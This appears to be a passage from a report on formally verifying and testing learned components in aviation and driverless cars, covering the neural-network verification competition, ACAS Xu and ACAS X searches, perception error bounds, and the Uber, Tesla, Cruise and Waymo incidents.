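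Real driving conditions change images far more. A branch in front of a stop sign may replace half of the sign's pixels with unrelated values, which puts the new image well outside the region the proof covers. Engineers could check a million photographs and still have no proof about the next one the camera takes. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove such a rule for all inputs at once, by comparing two copies of a network on slightly different inputs, but they succeeded only on small networks.

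The results most relevant to driving are discouraging. The traffic sign task used three photographs for each of three classifiers and allowed each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 units. No tool proved any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. Results for the object detector were better, but it takes in images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

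Developers can train networks to be easier to check, but this makes them less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, one such network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool could also prove that the answer stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2 units out of 255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 units classified only 57.2% correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5%.

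### When the tools are wrong

Like SAT solvers, these tools can contain bugs. In the competition, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as wrong. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, NeuralSAT gave 94, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers also counted a reported violation as wrong if the tool supplied no valid counterexample, so not all of these answers were false proofs.

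False proofs are the more dangerous kind of error and harder to catch. The organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance, so they could reject a proof only if another tool found a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample in the other 77, but the team that designed the task had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

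To expose such errors, some tasks contain hidden counterexamples or have answers that the designers know. One task turns 100 SAT problems with known answers into networks, using the same idea as the proof by Katz and colleagues. Certificates like those that SAT solvers produce would be a better solution, and the organisers hope to require them eventually.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the computer on an aircraft rounds the result of almost every calculation. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

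Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the stated limits very slightly, so one tool could prove a rule while another "refuted" it, and both would get points. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's inputs to respect the limits exactly. They still accepted small discrepancies in the network's output, but a counterexample with such a discrepancy could no longer overturn another tool's proof. When a result is very close to the limit, the verdict can still depend on which software runs the network. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter rule than they need.

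### Proofs for systems with cameras

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and this is a bigger obstacle to checking a rule such as "never miss a pedestrian" than computing time. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues get around this by putting a bound on the error in what the perception system reports, such as an aircraft's position relative to the runway. They then prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe as long as the error stays within that bound. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit, without knowing how the speedometer works.

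*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a conventional program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft starts about 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down or abandon the landing.

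In the second step, Li and colleagues calculated a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach if all the errors stayed within the bound, and proved that this region always lies inside the boxes. They could do this because they had equations for the aircraft's motion and its controller.

The first step is only statistical, because the researchers had no equations for the camera or the weather, and the perception system was too complicated for the tools that verify networks. They compared its estimates with the true position in a sample of simulated images. They needed ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples to show that the true share of estimates inside the bound was within ε of the measured share, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates were inside the bound.

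The proof assumes that every estimate is within the bound. In a further 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates were, so the assumption failed about 14 times per landing on average. All 30 landings were safe, even though one left the region that Li and colleagues had calculated. A few bad estimates may do little harm if good ones follow, but the proof doesn't establish that. By the 3/p rule, 30 safe landings show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten would fail.

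Engineers can widen the bound so that more estimates fall inside it, but the controller must then handle larger errors, and the proof may fail. They can also collect more samples, but by the same rule they would need 3 million independent samples, all inside the bound, to show that fewer than one estimate in a million falls outside it. Consecutive images from one landing are not independent, because the same glare can spoil all of them.

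The sample must also resemble the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold if those conditions change. Mitra told Quanta Magazine that the guarantee that a network stays within its bounds is "statistical". *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025), also co-written by Mitra, treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution and adds a step that checks the guarantee for the setting where the system will operate.

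The method can still identify dangerous conditions. When the proof failed, Li and colleagues' program removed the lighting conditions that caused the largest errors and tried again. After 12 rounds it had a set of conditions for which the proof succeeded. This set excluded most very dim and very bright light, as expected, but also one range of nearly normal light in which glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. In simulated landings under the excluded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes in eight cases out of ten. An operator could use this result to decide when the system may land an aircraft.

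In the earlier version of the method, described in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), the researchers first chose the size and shape of the error bound so that the controller would be provably safe, and then measured how well the bound matched the real perception system. This order clearly separates what is proved from what is measured, but the match between the bound and the real system is still known only from measurement.

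Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. One task in the 2026 competition used this approach to check a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The second network generates the camera view from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. Checking both networks together reduces the problem to these four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 cases. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they would not apply to a snow-covered taxiway if it never generates one.

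Bounding errors works best when the system estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a runway that is certainly there. If a detector misses a pedestrian, engineers have no position estimate to add a safety margin to. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told Quanta Magazine that landing requires both lining up with the runway and making sure it is free of obstacles. The landing study by Li and colleagues dealt only with lining up.

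### Cheaper proofs of ordinary code

AI has recently made it much less work to prove things about ordinary software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

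One of the new proofs concerns a library for a type of computer chip. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The rule is the same for every program and easy to state, that a program may read and write only memory that belongs to it, so Claude's task was to find the proof.

Li and colleagues note that a perception system built from learned components generally has no specification to check it against. Neither a faster way to find proofs nor a proof about the code that runs the network supplies one. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could run a good detector or a terrible one. What the detector recognises depends on the millions of numbers that training produced, so proving that the code never causes a memory error would not change which cyclists the car misses.

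Making proofs easier to produce helps more with the parts around the network than with the network itself. A monitor, a brake controller or a program that switches to a backup consists of ordinary code, and engineers can often write down what it should do. The tools that check neural networks are also ordinary programs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created one of them, Vibecheck, in two months by having Claude write the code. It still finished second in the 2026 competition, with 3,108 solved cases and no wrong answers. Proofs about such tools, or certificates for their results, would make it safer to rely on them.

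An AI system could also suggest specifications for a detector, but people would have to judge whether they were right. That can be difficult even with five inputs, as the developers of ACAS Xu found when 35 networks broke a rule that turned out to be too strict.

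## Does simulation miss failures that complete search finds? Evidence from avionics

In the case that researchers have studied most closely, random simulation revealed that neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions could fail, but it missed some kinds of dangerous encounter that a complete search found. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. Katz and colleagues had checked only single pieces of the networks' advice, but avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, which depends on a whole sequence of advice.

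In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that no such sequence ends in a near-collision, which they defined as the aircraft having lost vertical separation while less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

They made assumptions that favoured the system. Its sensors were perfect, the drone followed each piece of advice exactly and at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Real flights are harder, but if the system fails under these assumptions, noisy sensors or a slow response can't be the cause.

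### Working backwards from every near-collision

One way to search is to start when the intruder comes into range and follow the encounter forwards. Most encounters end harmlessly, so much of that effort goes to waste. Bak and Tran started from the near-collisions instead and worked backwards:

1. Take a group of similar near-collisions, for example those in which the drone is flying roughly north at 100 to 200 feet per second and its latest advice was a strong right turn.
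2. Calculate where both aircraft were one second earlier. The latest advice determines how the drone turned, so this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and drop the states in which they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is the limit of the system's range.

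If the search gets back to the limit of the range, it has found a complete path from the intruder's first appearance to a near-collision. If it runs out of states for every group, no such path exists.

Step 3 requires a finite number of states. Bak and Tran therefore rounded the inputs before passing them to the networks, at first to steps of 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. They could then run a network once on each rounded state without reasoning about its ReLUs, so the method works for any type of network with few enough inputs.

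At this level of rounding, 4 squares cover the drone's possible positions around the intruder. The drone's speed is divided into 11 ranges, the intruder's speed into 12 and the drone's heading into 240. There are also 5 options for the previous advice and 2 for vertical movement, as the aircraft either stay at the same height or approach each other vertically. Multiplying these numbers gives 1,267,200 groups of near-collisions to start from.

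The search usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute on a cloud server with 128 virtual processors. Rounding the inputs might have caused these failures, so Bak and Tran replayed them with exact inputs. The original networks still steered the drone into near-collisions.

The most worrying case was a tail chase. The intruder was about ten nautical miles behind the drone and flying at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound, while the drone flew at 114. The drone was already moving away from the intruder's path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away if both aircraft had flown straight. Instead, the networks advised a gentle right turn and kept the drone turning for almost a minute, which took it back into the intruder's path. The aircraft ended up 254 feet apart.

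Engineers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause some near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In another case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. A third case, which lasted 159 seconds, seems to result from how the networks receive the intruder's direction, as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When an intruder directly behind the drone moves slightly to one side, the angle jumps from one end of this scale to the other. Just after such a jump, and a few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

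### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation performed under the same assumptions. They ran it in batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number the developers had used, and drew the starting directions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same height and another 100 with the aircraft approaching each other vertically.

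| | Same height | Approaching vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Chance that a batch finds none | Less than one in a million | 93% |
| Fastest drone in any simulated near-collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Drone speed in a near-collision found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

If near-collisions occur independently and batches contain 0.07 of them on average, the chance that a batch contains none is e^(−0.07), or about 93%.

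Testers who ran one batch of the second kind would therefore probably have seen no failures. By the 3/p rule, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that fewer than two such encounters in a million end in a near-collision. The claim would have been correct, because the rate in these simulations was about one in 21 million. But they would not have known that the system could fail this way, so they could not have fixed the problem.

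Simulation worked much better when both aircraft were at the same height. A single batch would almost certainly have shown that the networks were unsafe, so a developer deciding only whether to reject them did not need a complete search. Random simulation might also have found something like the tail chase. The drone in the tail chase flew at 114 feet per second, and drones in the simulated near-collisions at the same height averaged 133 feet per second.

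Simulation was most misleading about which conditions were dangerous. In 150 million encounters at the same height, it never produced a near-collision with a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second. An engineer might have concluded that faster drones were safe and restricted the system to them, but the complete search found a failure at 882 feet per second. The failure at 964 feet per second was more marginal, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.

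Random sampling is also a weak baseline. Adaptive stress testing, which learns where to look for likely failures, might have found more of these cases, but Bak and Tran did not compare their method with it. They also sampled all speeds evenly, so their simulations included far more extreme encounters than real traffic would, and the results don't show how often the networks would fail in service.

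The developers' 1.5 million simulations were closer to real flying, with noisy sensors and manoeuvring aircraft. The developers used them to estimate the probability of a near-collision at about one in 10,000, but the simulations did not show whether the noise or the system was responsible. Bak and Tran removed the noise and showed that the system was at fault in some encounters.

### What the proof covers

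Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They also rounded more finely, to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. This time the search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a near-collision.

This proves the rounded-input system safe only for very fast drones. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. When Bak and Tran extended the search down to 950 feet per second, the proof failed.

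The original networks could still fail in the proven speed range because they receive exact inputs and may give different advice between the rounded values. Engineers could make the proof apply to a real system by building the rounding into its software. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table, usually with slightly worse performance. Bak and Tran suggest such a system might be easier to certify.

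The search also checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, they get 2,400 feet closer between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it without the search detecting a near-collision. Bak and Tran mention that enlarging the checked regions could close this gap, but they did not do this.

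Finally, the failures belong to an early prototype. They don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had made the problem easier by fixing the speeds. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they built two simplified systems, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a network-checking tool to find all the advice the networks might give in each cell. From this they calculated all the cells the aircraft could reach in the next second, and repeated the process until no new cells appeared. This method can raise false alarms because it may include states that the real system could never reach. But if it finds no near-collisions, none are possible under its assumptions.

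Both systems passed, but small changes to the assumptions could make the proof fail. When pilots took three seconds to respond, the climbing and descending system could reach many near-collisions. A pilot still following old advice might pass through the intruder's height, the system would then reverse its advice, and this could repeat. Julian and Kochenderfer restored safety in this case by preventing a second reversal. For the turning system, they could no longer prove safety when its estimates of the intruder's position could be off by up to 5%.

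The proof for the turning system assumed that the drone flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Bak and Tran applied their method to the ACAS Xu prototype at the same two speeds, again with rounded inputs. The search took only 61 seconds and found no path to a near-collision. This proof was valid, but an engineer who stopped there would have missed the networks' failures at many other speeds.

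In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) also fixed the speeds, at 700 feet per second for the drone and 600 for the intruder, but checked the aircraft's positions continuously instead of once a second. In about 12 days of computing, they proved the ACAS Xu networks safe from 90.3% of the possible starting states. The other 9.7% may also be safe, because a failed proof can result from approximation errors as well as real dangers. The proved share was lowest, at about 75%, when the intruder approached from the left or right. They suggest using the result in a runtime monitor that hands control to a more robust system whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

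### Checking 648 billion pieces of advice

The version of ACAS X for airliners looks up its advice in a table of scores rather than using a neural network. A computer optimised the scores using a model of how aircraft are likely to move. This is not quite statistical AI, but it raises similar problems because nobody wrote the entries by hand.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the table while the system was still in development. They first derived formulas for when each piece of advice is safe and proved them correct with a theorem prover. They then compared the formulas with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its points. They defined a near-collision more strictly than Bak and Tran did, requiring the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically as well as 500 feet horizontally.

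Suppose an airliner and an intruder are flying level towards each other at the same height, and the system tells the airliner's pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. To be safe, the airliner must be at least 100 feet higher than the intruder before they come within 500 feet horizontally. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the strength of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The slowest response takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate, gaining 39 feet, and about 2.4 seconds more to gain the other 61 feet. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder needs more than about 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who climbs faster will be higher by then, so this one calculation covers every permitted response.

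Some encounters begin so late that no advice can prevent a near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues therefore counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advice failed the safety condition and some other advice would have met it. With a three-second delay in the pilot's response, they found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all points.

In one of them, the airliner was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder was 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate. Without any advice, the aircraft would have crossed altitudes while still far apart horizontally, and would have been about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they met. The table's advice was "do not climb". Levelling off as instructed would have reduced the vertical distance to 67 feet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet. Their exhaustive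 check, done before the system was in use, led the development team to begin improving that part of the design.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were probably less serious. The first study assumed that the pilot would follow each piece of advice indefinitely, but ACAS X can correct its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin et al., 2016) allowed for a later correction. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of the points, depending on how quickly and strongly the pilot responded. Some of these may also be false alarms, because the formulas are slightly too conservative.

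The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, yet Jeannin and colleagues describe it as a thorough test and not a verification. In a real encounter, the aircraft's positions and speeds usually fall between the points of the table, so the system blends the scores of the surrounding points. The blend can favour advice that isn't the best choice at any of those points. Checking every entry in the table therefore didn't cover every situation in which pilots will use it.

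The study also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and it left out ACAS X's adjustments for nearby ground or for several intruders. Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using their formulas in flight, for example by having the system replace any advice that fails the safety condition.

Proofs of this kind used to take a lot of human work. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original proof took hundreds of hours, while a newer method generates the formula for the safe region automatically from the aircraft's path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reused the ACAS X theorem to show how engineers can rewrite a model without proving its safety again from the beginning.

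### When 1.97 million test states cover 2.62%

Testers who cannot prove a system safe can at least measure how much of its operating range they have tested. Under European aviation guidance, tests should cover all of that range. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for VerticalCAS, the simplified climbing and descending system.

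The researchers divided the intruder's relative height into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft meet into 60. With nine possibilities for the previous advice, this gives about 55 million combinations. They reduced these to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and holding the intruder's vertical speed fixed.

They then removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. For example, the aircraft can climb or descend by at most about 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left it cannot come within 100 feet of the height of a level-flying intruder more than 633 feet above or below it. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

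The researchers' records from earlier simulations contained 1.97 million states, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The earlier tests had not aimed for full coverage, so they kept returning to the same few situations. Covering each of the 74,415 missing combinations once would take less than 4% as many states as the researchers already had, so the number of tests was not the problem. Their program lists the missing combinations so that engineers can test them next.

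Even full coverage would not prove the system safe. A combination counts as covered whether or not the system's advice was right. Each combination also spans 30 feet of height, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time, so a single recorded state leaves many others untested. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Ignoring the previous advice creates another gap. In Julian and Kochenderfer's version of VerticalCAS, the previous advice determines which of nine networks is used. If the coverage study's system works the same way, a test of one network could mark a combination as covered even if the other eight have never run on it.

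Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also risky, because they are harmless only if the system does not intervene. In the ACAS Xu tail chase, which involved turns instead of climbs, the system created danger where there was none. A test programme that excluded such encounters in advance could report full coverage without finding the fault.

### Search in conventional drone software

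Conventional flight software can also have too many cases to check. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, looked for crashes caused by sensor failures in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source programs for controlling drones. A drone with seven sensors has 127 combinations of failed sensors. If a failure can begin at any of 1,000 moments in a second, there are 127,000 cases for every second of flight, and each simulated flight can take minutes.

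Their program, Avis, concentrates on moments when the drone changes mode, for example from flying home to landing. Bugs are likely there because programmers often write the response to a failed sensor with only one mode in mind. In one bug, the sensors that track the drone's motion fail when it is less than two metres above the ground. The software tries to fly home using GPS, when finishing the landing would have been safer. GPS is too imprecise for a manoeuvre so close to the ground, and the drone crashes.

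Taylor and colleagues gave each of four search methods two hours on each of two test flights per program:

| Method | Unsafe cases found |
|---|---|
| Avis | 165 |
| Machine learning with an improved search order | 70 |
| Random | 5 |
| Machine learning with its original search order | 2 |

Many of the 165 unsafe cases that Avis found shared a cause. Together they revealed ten previously unknown bugs, two of which developers had confirmed by the time of the study. The machine-learning methods used past examples to predict which failures would be dangerous. They missed the landing bug, and Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a lack of dangerous landings in the training data.

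Landing took up less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Random search would have needed nearly ten hours for a 98% chance of finding the bug, but Avis found it in one hour. None of these searches was complete, so the large differences came from how well each method chose its cases. Judging incomplete search only by its random version therefore underrates it. However, Avis relies on knowing that bugs cluster around mode changes, and nobody has shown that neural network failures cluster in a way that a search could exploit as easily.

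### Hazards found in analysis and documented harm

Almost all of this evidence concerns hazards that researchers found in calculations or simulations. The ACAS Xu networks that steered drones into near-collisions were prototypes. Those near-collisions, the ones in the ACAS X table and the drone crashes that Avis found all took place on a computer. None of these studies documents an accident in which a learned component hurt someone.

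The drone study's closest evidence of harm is its survey of bug reports. After removing duplicates and unclear reports, Taylor and colleagues had 215 bugs that developers of ArduPilot and PX4 had fixed between 2016 and 2019. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that made drones crash. The bugs are faults in conventional software, and the survey does not count injuries.

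Jeannin and colleagues mention one real disaster, the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in Germany. It happened because air traffic control and TCAS, the conventional predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting instructions. Even a complete search would have missed this danger if it had modelled only TCAS and the two aircraft, and not a controller who might contradict the system.

The studies support the claim that, for systems with a few numerical inputs, complete search can find dangerous cases that random simulation is likely to miss, early enough for engineers to fix them. How many accidents this would prevent depends on how often real aircraft would meet those cases, which none of the complete searches measured.

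## Can dangerous road situations be listed in advance? Evidence from driverless cars

Most of the situations in which automated cars have failed on public roads were ordinary enough to list in advance, such as people crossing the road between crossings, school buses stopping to let children off and road crews closing lanes. The cars usually failed on a particular version of a situation, and a fix for one version often did not cover the next.

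Researchers describe driving situations at several levels of detail. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, use "functional scenario" for a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses between crossings". A "logical scenario" adds ranges, for example for the pedestrian's speed and the time of day, and a single test fixes one value from each range. A list of functional scenarios can be fairly short, but the number of possible tests is "virtually infinite". Zhang and colleagues know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely, so a developer can't be sure that even the short list is finished.

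### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had tracked her for 5.6 seconds as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the software's record of those seconds. This is how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

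| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

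The software normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path. But whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as stationary. If the label then stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted that the object would follow its lane. Neither prediction put the woman in front of the car, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

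The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians a likely destination only near a crossing. Elsewhere it could extrapolate from a pedestrian's speed, but only if the label stayed the same.

The software did not treat a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software waited a second before braking, and then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. From 45 miles per hour, stopping within the software's braking limits takes about 42 metres, and the car had little more than 20 metres left. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

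Pedestrians could have been expected to cross there, because the central strip had a brick path that looked like a walkway and four signs against crossing.

The software might still have passed a test with an ordinary pedestrian if the pedestrian's label had stayed the same. Testers needed someone whose label was likely to change, such as a person pushing a bicycle. They could also have tested every sequence of labels, though not every possible camera image. They would check that the software always predicts that an object moving steadily towards the car's lane will enter it, whatever labels the object receives. With four labels and ten updates, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, and a computer could run the prediction software on all of them for a range of speeds and positions.

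This death therefore probably counts as avoidable harm. Uber changed the software to take an object's earlier positions into account. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That claim covers only the crash Uber already knew about, and the company agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, before the new software had much of a record.

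### A fatal crash that happened twice

Tesla's Autopilot assists a human driver, who must watch the road and remains responsible. Its crashes are weaker evidence about driverless software, because each one also involves a driver who did not step in. But one pair of crashes is directly relevant to whether listing a situation is enough.

In May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove at 74 miles per hour into the side of a lorry trailer crossing the highway. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the driver died. In March 2019, in Delray Beach, also in Florida, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer at about 69 miles per hour. The Tesla's driver, who had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, was killed. Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the system to respond to crossing traffic.

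This danger was already known by 2019. After the first crash, Tesla made several changes, including stricter warnings for drivers who took their hands off the wheel, but drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings and checks on drivers. Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. A better search for dangerous situations would have added little here, because Tesla already knew about this one and chose to rely on drivers to handle it.

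### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software had lost track of her and recorded the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

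Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in such cases. It estimated that without the change, a similar accident would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, its cars had at most a 39% chance of having even one such accident in the roughly 5 million miles they had driven without a human driver. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven, the same fault would have caused about 3 to 27 accidents.

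Few testers would have listed one car throwing a pedestrian under another, but they could have listed what a car must do afterwards. For example, it could stay still after any impact until a person has checked around and underneath it. That rule covers every way someone can end up under a car, and it works even if the software can't identify what the car hit. However, cars would also block roads after minor bumps.

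Nobody found out how well Cruise's fix worked in driverless traffic. California had suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024.

### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that were stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

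Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for this between late September and mid-November, and no collisions. It updated all of its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November and issued a formal recall in December.

When Waymo changed one part of the software, it also changed how another part behaved, so this fault could appear in situations the cars had already met. Before releasing the change, engineers could have replayed earlier encounters with school buses in simulation and looked for cars that no longer stayed stopped. This test might well have caught the fault, even though it would not have covered every possible situation.

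NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a different kind of violation, in which a car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car crossed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then turned left around it. A test in which the car meets the bus from ahead or behind would not cover that approach.

In January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. Even a complete check of the driving software would have missed this failure if its designers had assumed that remote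 workers always answer correctly.

Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by the middle of that month, School Transportation News reports. In one case there, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

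The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there were, for example, 12 violations in those two months and 24 in the next eight, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders can't check whether the rate fell, because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

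### Closed lanes, floods and an officer out of sight

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows more clearly how one version of a situation can follow another. The figures for spring come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those for autumn from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*:

| Dates in 2026 | Events | What the cars did |
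|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. The Bay Area cars then failed in a different way. Some did not recognise the work zone, and in some the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The software update helped the cars recognise work zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the cars if they might be in one.

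Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, so the 11 events in the autumn happened after the remedy. They probably include three Waymo cars entering a construction closure on Highway 101, which Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

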